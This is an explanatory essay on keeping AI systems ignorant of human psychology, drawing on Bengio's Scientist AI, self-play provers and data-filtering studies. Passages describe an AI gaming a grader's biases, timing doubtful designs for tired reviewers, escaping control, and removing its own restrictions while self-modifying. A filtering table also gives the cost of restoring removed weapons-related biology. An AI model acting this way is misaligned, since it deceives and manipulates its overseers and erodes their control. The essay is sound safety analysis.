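Suppose an engineer grades several thousand arguments for new alloys, marks down any that skip a step, and tends to accept any that cite a familiar simulator. A model that learns to earn high grades may learn to include every step, as the engineer intended, but it may also learn to cite the simulator. If it does, the engineer's approval is no longer an independent audit in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, even though the subject is metallurgy.

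Developers could avoid this by grading only results, and Shah noted that amplification can work that way. It would then resemble AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by playing against itself and learning from who won. Neither Shah nor Garrabrant was enthusiastic about this version. Operators would know that the AI's answers had scored well on the cases they could test, but they would not have shaped any of the reasoning it used on cases they couldn't test, such as designing a bridge to stand for a hundred years.

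Process feedback thus gives operators more influence over how an AI reasons and gives the AI more information about the operators. Shah considered this a good trade because operators have other ways to check an AI. They can train it on cases designed to provoke bad behavior, look inside it for concepts related to deception, and examine what it would have done in different circumstances. Shah thought this path could perhaps halve the risk and was more than a hundred times as likely to work as an approach without human models. Shah also feared that a STEM AI far beyond human ability could quickly learn about people anyway. Garrabrant did not think any available plan was likely to work, and therefore wanted researchers to pursue both approaches. These were guesses made in conversation in 2021, and neither researcher offered data.

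### Current assistants

The leading AI companies have since gone much further toward human models than a physics AI trained by amplification would require. Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models using a constitution published in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and want it to reflect care for people's "deep interests and intentions". To serve those interests, a model needs some idea of what they are.

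The constitution generally favors good judgment over strict rules, partly because rules fail in situations that nobody foresaw. This is the specification problem again, and Anthropic's response is to have the model understand the purpose behind a rule. Training on a rigid rule may also generalize badly. If developers taught Claude to recommend professional help whenever users mention emotions, even when this doesn't help them, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

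In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* states that models "need to understand human intentions and values" so that they can exercise judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. A behaviorist AI would lack most of this understanding. Memories that show what a user means by a vague request could also show which arguments the user finds hard to resist. As a safeguard, OpenAI wants its models to value strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

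Both documents state what the companies want and are not evidence that their models behave that way. The companies also do not rely on understanding alone. Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgment for now, because training is imperfect and a model could have harmful values without anyone knowing.

A proponent of behaviorism could even find support in the constitution. Askell and Carlsmith write that firm rules make the most sense when errors would do severe harm or when a model's judgment may not be robust enough. Both conditions would hold for a first AI that carries out a pivotal act. Anthropic wrote the constitution for assistants that millions of people talk to, and it does not claim that the same approach would suit an AI that builds molecular machines.

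### Scientist AI

Bengio has proposed a middle course, an AI that models people in depth but has no goals of its own. According to a 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues, an AI needs three things to pose a risk of escaping human control: intelligence (which includes knowledge), the ability to act on the world, and goals. Removing any one of them should prevent most of the danger. A behaviorist AI has less intelligence in this sense, because it lacks knowledge of minds. Bengio's design, called Scientist AI, mainly removes goals, and it also limits the system to answering questions with probabilities.

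Bengio traces unwanted goals to the way companies train current models. A model that learns to continue human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and further training to produce answers people like rewards it for how it affects them. Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but with labels. Almost everything people write would be labeled "someone wrote X", while "X is true" would be reserved for things like proofs, direct measurements and the output of programs. The system would then look for the facts that best explain the data, and for each statement someone wrote, it would have to consider the statement's truth as one possible explanation.

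Bengio gave 80,000 Hours the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. Scientist AI would infer that they share a false belief for psychological and cultural reasons. However many of them there were, it would not conclude that the Earth is flat, because that would conflict with everything else it knew. To find the better explanation, the system needs a good model of why people say things. An ordinary language model can report what a person would probably say about the Earth's shape, but users of Scientist AI could ask for the probability that the Earth is flat.

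The system could also act as a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action would cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. Bengio's answer to the specification problem is to have the system consider several interpretations of "harm" instead of requiring a formula. Suppose it assigns a 20% probability to the interpretation that counts moving graves as harm, and is certain that a barrier would move some. Even if the barrier is harmless under every other interpretation, the estimated probability of harm is 20%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would reject the plan. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio added that people would still have to decide what counts as right and wrong, preferably through democracy.

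Bengio thinks a system trained only to predict is very unlikely to end up with goals. His argument uses bits for a different purpose from Shah's. In Go, he said, perhaps one move in a hundred is good enough to win against a reasonable opponent, and a player has to make about a hundred such moves. Random play would win with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰⁰, so a winning strategy takes about 664 bits to specify. Taking power from people who are trying to prevent it would also require a long series of well-chosen steps, and a predictor is very unlikely to find them by accident unless something in its training rewards it for getting closer.

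Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned this into a theorem. They require that training never reward a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers may not even choose between two versions by comparing their errors after release, since a predictor can reduce its errors by making its own forecasts come true. Under this and other assumptions,

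P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favored some predictors over others, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The theorem does not specify the values of R or C. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is probably small because nothing in the training rewards those errors.

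Hubinger's concern about STEM AI, that modeling agents makes a model more likely to become an agent, applies fully here because the 2026 paper expects an honest predictor to model other agents' plans and deceptions. This is nearly the opposite of behaviorism. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden planner inside the predictor would either show up in the explanations the system gives for its answers or cause a pattern of errors that training penalizes. They concede that the system might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, which those explanations would not reveal.

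Keeping an AI ignorant of people would also protect against some risks that removing its goals would not. The 2025 paper acknowledges that someone could use Scientist AI to write propaganda, or could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and then doing it. A behaviorist AI would be bad at writing propaganda. Removing goals also does not solve the problem of mind crime.

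Scientist AI might sacrifice much less usefulness than behaviorism. Bengio agreed with his interviewer that adding such a system as a monitor would roughly double the computation needed for training, which is a modest sacrifice compared with giving up knowledge of people. However, nobody has yet built one to the full design. The 2026 paper lists what the data labeling must achieve but does not give a finished method, and Bengio said the plan was to start with a rough version to which the mathematics would probably not apply.

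The two designs could also work together. The 2025 paper discusses narrow AI, which is limited to one field, as another way to reduce risk, and suggests having Scientist AI check a narrow system's proposals. An engineering AI that knew nothing about people could design the flood barrier, and a predictor that understood the town could look for the cemetery. The designer would have no model of human approval to exploit, so the check would be closer to an independent audit. But developers would have to build a powerful system that understands people before the pivotal act, which the behaviorist proposal was meant to avoid.

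## Whether superhuman engineering can be learned without learning from people

Developers first have to make an AI without human models good at engineering, whether it works alone or has a predictor to check its designs. Today's leading models learned engineering largely from human writing, which also taught them a great deal about people. An AI that never saw such writing might not reach superhuman skill. If it did, the same skill might also work on people. Ngo and Yudkowsky argued mainly about the second possibility in 2021, while Shah and Garrabrant discussed the first.

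### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo thought developers could plausibly train an AI on theorems until it was far better than people at proving them but still had no goals in the outside world. One program might set problems for another to solve. Evolution shaped human brains for things like competing within a tribe and hardly at all for science, so Ngo concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

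Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what theorem proving requires will imagine it to be more separate from other skills than it is. He gave the example of an AI that only ever drives red cars but learns steering skills that also work on blue ones. He suggested that people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they use to chip handaxes and deal with other people. A very good theorem prover might then be close to a system that manipulates people, even if nobody had trained it to do so.

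A commenter on the transcript questioned how much the human case proves. Evolution never selected humans for proving theorems, so they must do it with abilities that evolved for something else. This shows that one kind of mind does mathematics with abilities it also uses to think about people. An AI trained on theorems from the start would not need to reuse those abilities.

The comparison also leaves out what an AI would have to know. Someone who can drive a red car needs no new facts to drive a blue one. To manipulate an operator, an AI needs facts that it can't get from theorems, such as what the operator fears or when the operator stops reading carefully. A general skill at guessing hidden causes and planning around them could carry over, and might let the AI learn about people quickly once it had information about them. Shah saw roughly this danger in a STEM AI far beyond human ability.

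Yudkowsky allowed an exception. He imagined aliens who would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Developers could then try to build a "shallow mind" that learned a huge number of fairly simple proof patterns through self-play and searched through them very widely, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but nothing in his view of intelligence ruled it out. Whether proving any real theorem could serve as a pivotal act is a separate question. Ngo had in mind something more ambitious, an AI that understood mathematics more deeply than people do but little else, except perhaps other sciences.

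Ngo and Yudkowsky both expected science to be harder to separate from other skills than mathematics, because a machine can check a proof but people have to judge scientific results. Yudkowsky added that a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular consequences. Ngo thought an AI could have a little of this ability without having a lot, depending on its training. For example, an AI trained only on experiments lasting a few hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a month. Yudkowsky answered with an example of a system that worked beyond the limits of its training material. As he remembered it, a language model trained on about 380 tokens (word fragments) at a time had kept working at about 4,000.

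### A rerun of evolution

In the 2021 debate, Shah agreed that an AI could do some superhuman science without learning from people, citing AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But Shah would have bet against training an AI to reason well about science in general this way. Evolution produced general reasoning without anyone to copy, and an AI that could not learn reasoning from people would need something like the same process. Shah thought learning from people was so much easier that it would probably be the best approach in most cases.

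Garrabrant answered that researchers can build in what they know about making good decisions without having the AI copy anyone. He suggested that people's ideas about how to decide well might be nearly as useful as examples of how they actually decide. Shah replied that every bit of good decision-making that designers specify speeds up the learning, and that training on human reasoning supplies many bits. Suppose a good method of reasoning takes 40 bits to pin down. A blind search would have to go through about a trillion candidates, but only about a million if the designers supplied 20 of the bits. Real training is much more efficient than blind search, but it benefits from the same kind of help. Garrabrant accepted that some system would still have to learn how to reason, and was mostly comparing how dangerous the two approaches were, not how difficult.

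Another participant pointed out that the successes of self-play have all been on problems where someone has written down every legal move and a test for success, so an unlimited computer could solve them by brute force. Garrabrant hoped that developers could turn parts of physics, such as how to build a quantum computer, into problems of this kind, but didn't know how to get from there to something like a reliable brain scanner.

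### Learning from rules alone

AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system, started with only the rules of a game. At first it moved at random, then learned from its results which moves and positions were promising. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it reached a superhuman level at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) in less than 24 hours and beat a world-champion program at each.

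The method worked for all three games, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well. Chess and Go have far more in common than chemistry and psychology do, so this is some evidence that skill at engineering would not quickly spread to understanding people. It is not strong evidence against Yudkowsky, because he had said that a design like this one, which pairs a pattern-recognizing network with a separate search program, would probably generalize more slowly than others.

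The same approach can produce mathematics. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) gave an agent three axioms of logic, such as A → (B → A), and one rule, which derives Y from X and "if X then Y". It gave the agent no theorems, proofs or practice problems. At each step the agent adds an axiom or applies the rule, and whenever this leaves a single formula, that formula is a theorem. The agent then trains on the steps that led to the theorem and uses it as a future goal. After each round, the program picks out very general theorems that the agent has trouble proving again and turns each into a single move for longer proofs.

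After six rounds and about 8.6 million steps, the agent had found tens of thousands of theorems, including 30% of 30 problems from a 1952 textbook. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model trained on an enormous amount of human text, proved about 23% of the same problems with one attempt at each. It did better when Ota and colleagues gave it some of the agent's theorems to use. This is the purest demonstration that useful mathematics can come from rules alone. But the agent worked only in propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words like "if" and "not" and cannot express ordinary arithmetic.

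In richer fields, a system also has to choose what is worth proving. Self-play provers often pair a program that proposes theorems with one that proves them, and the proposer tends to drift toward complicated but unimportant theorems. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as a network in which those with similar meanings are linked. It shows that if the network is well connected, moving randomly from theorem to theorem is enough to make the number of proved theorems grow exponentially. It also proposes a way to keep the theorems diverse. But an engineering AI would still need some way to tell which results mattered for its task, because proving more theorems doesn't necessarily mean progress toward a particular machine.

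### Geometry, physics and proteins

AlphaGeometry needed more help from people but still did not learn from human proofs. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) started with random geometric figures and used a deduction program to work out everything that followed from them. They then traced which parts of the figure each conclusion depended on. Some proofs used points that the conclusion did not mention, and from these a small language model learned when to add a new point to a figure, often the creative step in a geometry proof. In all, the model trained on 100 million synthetic theorems and proofs.

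Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students:

| Solver | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Best earlier program | 10 |
| Deduction program alone | 14 |
| Deduction program with points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Deduction program with rules of thumb written by people | 18 |
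| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

At this one job, a small model that had seen no human writing was a much better source of ideas than GPT-4, which was trained on text. None of the 30 problems had appeared in its training, so it could handle new problems within its field. But it could not work outside that field, and its specialized language could express only three quarters of the olympiad's ordinary geometry problems. To do the same in another field, developers would need a formal description of the subject, a way to generate random problems, a program that draws conclusions and a way to trace those conclusions back. Trinh and colleagues warn that each requires serious engineering, and that a good deduction program also requires deep expertise in the subject.

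In physics, simulation programs can play a similar part. McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Walrus*, trained a model on nineteen kinds of simulation from fields such as astrophysics, plasma physics and acoustics. After further training, it also predicted new systems, generally better than earlier models of its type. People supplied the equations and the simulation programs, but the model did not learn from text. Its predictions of how a fluid will move would help someone design a pump, but it doesn't decide what to build.

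DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on measured data because nobody could simulate the folding of most proteins accurately enough. The data included roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, along with databases of protein sequences from many species. In a blind test in 2020, most of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. It did much worse on proteins with few known relatives, and DeepMind had to redesign and retrain it before it could predict how proteins attach to DNA or to drugs.

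AlphaFold depended on an enormous amount of human work, but the coordinates of atoms in a protein contain almost no information about the people who measured them. Training material for a behaviorist AI should be judged by how much it reveals about minds, not by how much labor went into it. By that standard, AlphaFold is much closer to AlphaZero than to a chatbot, and it shows that an AI can gain superhuman skill from experimental science without also learning psychology.

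In a later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine an AI "as generally intelligent as a chimp" that was superhuman at science and could make progress in new areas. AlphaFold has far less general intelligence than a chimpanzee and predicts protein structures better than any biochemist, but it can't pose a new question or move into a new field. A pivotal act that required new technology would probably involve both.

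### Provers that begin with human mathematics

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, combines self-play with a lot of human writing. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, first trained it to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For the main stage, a language model translated about a million problems written by people into 80 million formal ones. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one and learned from its successes. Even a bad translation was useful because it still gave AlphaProof a precise statement to work on.

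At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. It spent two to three days on each problem it solved, practicing on variants of that problem. For problems that asked for a specific answer, a general language model first proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones.

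AlphaProof handled a much wider range of problems than AlphaGeometry, but its results were uneven. With its largest computing budget, it solved about 76% of past olympiad problems in number theory and 73% in algebra, but only 20% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Hubert and colleagues describe the text as essential for learning from a much smaller set of formal proofs. They also note that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research mathematicians have to invent new ones.

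In its first stage, AlphaProof trained on text about code and mathematics, which reveals much less about people than novels or online arguments do. But that text still contained examples of human reasoning. Shah's argument about evolution applies to an AI that has no such examples, so a system like AlphaProof would avoid much of the difficulty while learning relatively little psychology.

### The results of 2026

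General models trained on all kinds of human text have since gone well beyond competition problems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The day after its release, following several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

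In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that a smooth outside force can lead to infinite speeds. It is less clear how much of the method came from people. According to the same article, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the problem after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with a great deal of help from AI, that the breakdown can occur without any outside force (Terence Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*).

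General models also began doing work previously done by specialized systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes how the company's models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding across five targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026) that about 11% of the designs bound their targets. Specialized biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the results don't reflect the general models' abilities alone.

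These results show that starting with human text has been the easier route. It gave a single type of model enough skill to help solve famous problems in mathematics, design proteins and write software, while each system trained on rules, simulations or measurements stayed within a narrow field. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that a larger version of GPT-3, the leading text predictor of the time, would be enough to reach AGI. The models of 2026 are not a clean test of that, because developers add a great deal of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) after the training on text. But the results support Shah's expectation that learning to reason from people would be the best approach in most cases.

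The mathematical results from Claude and GPT-6 are weaker evidence about whether skill at engineering brings skill at manipulation. Both models learned about mathematics and people at the same time, so their success cannot show whether a model could learn about one without the other. Mathematical proofs can also be checked independently in Lean, where understanding people doesn't help a model get a false step accepted. No such program exists for checking whether a molecular machine will do what its designers want.

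### Why the other route is not closed

Companies have put far more money and computing power into general models than into systems that learn without human text, partly because customers want an assistant that can talk to them. The results so far therefore reflect this difference in investment as well as how well each approach works. A fair comparison would require similar investment in both.

Some researchers have made this kind of comparison on a small scale, using data that people did not write. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), models first trained on grids of symbols that changed step by step under random rules, and then on text. The initial training made them up to 6% better at predicting text and slightly better at some tests of reasoning. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also found that data from simple algorithms could teach skills that ordinary text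 did not. Models might therefore learn some general habits of reasoning, such as tracking distant connections, without human examples.

A later experiment greatly weakened this evidence. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced most of the benefit of the changing grids, but it disappeared when they chose better starting values for the network. When each method used the same total amount of computing, models trained partly on synthetic data never predicted text better than models trained only on human text, even when only 100 million tokens of text were available and had to be reused. Synthetic data helped when it came with extra computing and text was very scarce, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. The models also lost what they had learned from the synthetic data once training moved on to text.

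This is good evidence about the most efficient way to train a language model, but much weaker evidence about a STEM AI, because Stern and colleagues judged their models mainly on how well they predicted web pages, along with general tests of language and reasoning. A model that had learned to design turbines from simulations would do badly on those measures. The experiments also used small models, with at most a tenth of the computing going to synthetic data, so they did not test training on synthetic data alone.

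At least one company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from experience. Its founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round ever in Europe. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) calls it an "anti-LLM" company, meaning it rejects large language models as the way forward. If the company succeeded, that would answer Shah's doubt that general reasoning can be learned without human examples at a reasonable cost. But the result might not be a behaviorist AI, since a system that learns by trial and error in a world with people will learn about them too.

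Developers who want an AI ignorant of psychology could also take a less extreme approach than starting from bare rules, by training it on mathematics, code, technical writing, laboratory measurements and simulations and leaving out most of what people have written about themselves. AlphaProof shows that the mathematical part of this training can produce a strong prover, and AlphaFold shows how much a system can learn from measurements. Nobody has combined these kinds of training to produce a general engineer. Such an AI would need to move between fields about as easily as Claude or GPT-6 does, and it is unknown how much of that ability comes from the wide range of human topics they were trained on.

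## Ways to keep knowledge of people out, and how well they hold

Developers could keep an AI ignorant of people by training it mainly on mathematics, code and measurements. They could also design it so that it cannot think about minds in any depth, remove unwanted knowledge after training, or watch its internal workings for thoughts about people. Researchers have tried several of these methods on real models, but nearly always to remove a narrow subject such as virology or medicine. Their experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about whether a model could be ignorant of people in general.

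### Choosing the training material

Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human-made text and video. AlphaZero's board games are a very simple version of such a world. An engineering AI would probably need technical writing too, and its developers would then have to filter out whatever that writing reveals about people.

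In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to compile a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more of these terms, which removed about 8% of the training data. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) from scratch, with and without filtering. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the dangerous subject and did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated questions.

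Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) got a smaller effect when they filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* compares six ways to recognize documents containing this information. A large model with written instructions did best on artificial test documents. But when the researchers added the large model to the filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data became slightly better at answering questions about weapons. They suspected the test documents didn't resemble real ones closely enough.

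Removing whole documents often discards too much, since an article about growing vegetables indoors may mention food poisoning only once. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, to try to teach models biology but not medicine. This removed as much medical knowledge as dropping whole documents did, with less damage to biology. It also worked better on larger models. An ordinary model needed only about 1/7,000 as much computing to match their largest filtered model on medical text, compared with about 1/30 when they dropped whole documents. The filtered models still lost a little of their knowledge of biology, but none of their knowledge of more distant subjects. An AI that knew no psychology might likewise be worse at designing a cockpit but no worse at metallurgy.

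Biologists have already released models trained on filtered data. The training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Other researchers have tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on chosen material. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes one set of these tests. In another study, fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of Evo 2's abilities, but nobody knew how good an unfiltered Evo 2 would have been.

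Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, avoided this problem by training protein models both with and without viral proteins. The larger the model, the more filtering reduced its skill with viruses. But most of the loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. Filtering made almost no difference to how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in influenza's family. An average score can hide differences like these, so a test that averaged over many topics in psychology could miss that an AI was still very good at predicting when reviewers stop reading.

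| Study | Subject removed | Effect of filtering | Effort to restore the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | Scores no better than chance when the model judged each answer separately | Up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, or roughly $50 of computing |
| Chen and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Correct answers fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% | Not tested |
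| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Scores near chance on two sets of medical exam questions | 13 times as much text as after unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | The largest model made 36% of the usual gain from size in predicting viral mutations | $47 to $79 of computing |

Maiwald and colleagues' $50 estimate assumes that someone already has the right material for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues thought this material might be the real obstacle, because a fairly harmless set of documents and test questions on the subject had cost more than $200,000 to make. But material about people is free and plentiful, and an AI that kept learning while it worked among people would come across it even if no one tried to undo the filtering.

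Knowledge of people is also spread across many more documents than knowledge of virology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. Psychology is a broad field, which should help, but people reveal some of it in almost everything they write.

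Suppose a collection holds 500 million documents and a filter catches 98% of those it should. If 1% of the documents concern virology, 100,000 of these will slip through. If half of the documents show something about how people think, 5 million will. Such a filter can also remove a lot of material that should be kept. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. Models can also learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early language model that learned basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

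### Models that should not know the future

Some researchers have attempted a much wider exclusion by training models only on text from before a chosen year, to keep out everything that happened later. Their rule is clear because it depends only on when a text was written.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. A smaller, earlier version correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some New Deal laws. The larger one had also learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Such facts can get into the training data through misdated documents, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added to old books.

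For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) deleted library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their training text. When they asked the resulting model about 1,168 later events, the leakiest version showed some knowledge of about seven. But that version showed knowledge of only a fifth of the earlier events they asked about, so its failure to recall later ones is weak evidence that the text was clean. They traced two leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications filed under the year they began.

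Developers can also put back what they removed when they teach a model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues had Claude grade their model's answers, and after this training the smaller version wrote in the list format of modern websites. Grades carry information about whoever gives them, which is the same problem Shah and Garrabrant saw in process feedback. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by building their example answers almost entirely from words in the old documents.

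They warn that modern social values could also have leaked into their model. A list of dated events would not reveal this, so someone would have to think of the right questions and judge the answers. Developers of a behaviorist AI would have the same problem with most of what they wanted to exclude, since motives and attitudes aren't tied to dates.

### What a set of drawings reveals

Even a filter that removed all writing about people would leave the things people make in the data, and an AI could still learn about people from those. Kumar and Garrabrant use the term "implicit human model" for knowledge of people that an AI picks up from tasks that seem unrelated to them, even abstract puzzles.

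Suppose developers train an AI on the drawings for a metal press and remove every sentence about the people who use it. The drawings might still contain these details:

| Detail in the drawings | What it suggests about the users |
|---|---|
| The controls are about a meter above the floor | They stand up to work, and are roughly a certain height |
| Two start buttons, 60 centimeters apart, must go down together | They have two hands, and might otherwise leave one under the press |
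| The press stops when its guard is open, and the switch that detects this is out of reach | They would open the guard to save time, and some would hold the switch down |
| The power switch has room for six padlocks | Several people repair the press at once and don't rely on one another's memory |
| Each sheet has boxes for "drawn by", "checked by" and "approved by" | They make mistakes, and some have authority over others |

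The developers could easily delete the boxes at the bottom of each sheet, but deleting the second start button would teach the AI to design a press that crushes hands.

The boxes can reveal much more than a chain of command if they include times. For example, an archive might hold 200 sheets, 40 of them approved after five in the afternoon. If later revisions corrected errors in 20 sheets, including 14 of the late ones, then the approver missed an error on 35% of the late sheets but on less than 4% of the others. An AI could work this out from the archive of drawings alone and would then know when to submit a doubtful design.

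A human reader sees all this quickly because they already know what impatience and fatigue are. An AI that had never encountered either might treat the two buttons as an arbitrary rule of press design. How much the AI learns about people from the drawings therefore depends on how well it can infer what it hasn't been told.

### Working out what is missing

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this kind of inference. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. No single distance was enough to determine the city, so the model had to combine evidence from many training examples.

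In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) studied a problem closer to recognizing someone from their behavior. They trained GPT-4o on the names and described habits of several invented chatbots, but not on any of their conversations. When shown typical responses from the chatbots, the model could correctly name at least one of them. An AI that had read a description of its operators might similarly work out from their corrections which operator it was dealing with.

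*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024), however, found that every model it tested was weak at combining facts from training to infer new ones, even when the related facts appeared next to each other. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models reason much better, so this weakness offers little protection now.

The model in the Paris experiment already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to work out that this was the missing name. An AI that had never learned about people would have a harder task, because it would have to come up with the idea of a mind. The studies therefore show that developers cannot rely on small gaps in a model's knowledge staying empty, but not that a model would fill a gap as large as psychology.

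An AI may also not need to infer anything about people if its job supplies the information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on 1,000 questions when each came with a passage that contained the answer. Levine and colleagues found a modest version of this in a model whose training text came from before digital computers. After seeing some short computer programs, the model correctly reversed a function that encoded messages by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its successes were one-line programs or small changes to examples. A filter on training data would therefore have to extend to everything the AI reads at work, including shift logs and messages from its operators.

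### Restricting thought by design

Arbital's first design lets the AI see evidence about people but stops it from explaining that evidence in any depth. Suppose the AI has to predict the water pressure in a town's pipes, which drops at halftime in a televised football match because thousands of people get up at once. It may use a table of average demand for each hour, but it must notice and stop when a better prediction would require asking why people all get up at the same time.

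The design may also need a nonperson predicate, a test that screens out any computation that might be a person. As Yudkowsky describes it, the test may wrongly flag a harmless program but must never clear a person. A test that flagged everything would meet this standard but leave the AI unable to compute anything, so Arbital adds that the test must clear enough harmless computations for the AI to work. Arbital also says the test must have no loopholes. An AI that searches hard for accurate predictions might find one, perhaps by dividing a simulated person into parts that each pass. The test would have to cover the AI's subprograms and planned changes to itself as well as its models of the world.

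A nonperson predicate would protect against mind crime but do little against manipulation. It would allow a table showing which reviewers approve doubtful designs late in the day, since the table is certainly not a person, but the AI could use that table to get a doubtful design approved. The AI would therefore also need a limit on what its human models may contain.

Any limit must survive the AI's changes to itself. An AI that improves its own forecasting program could find that it predicts water pressure better after removing the ban on thinking about viewers. Arbital calls such bans epistemic exclusions and lists reflective stability as a requirement, meaning that the AI would keep the bans when it rewrites itself. It doesn't provide a method for achieving this.

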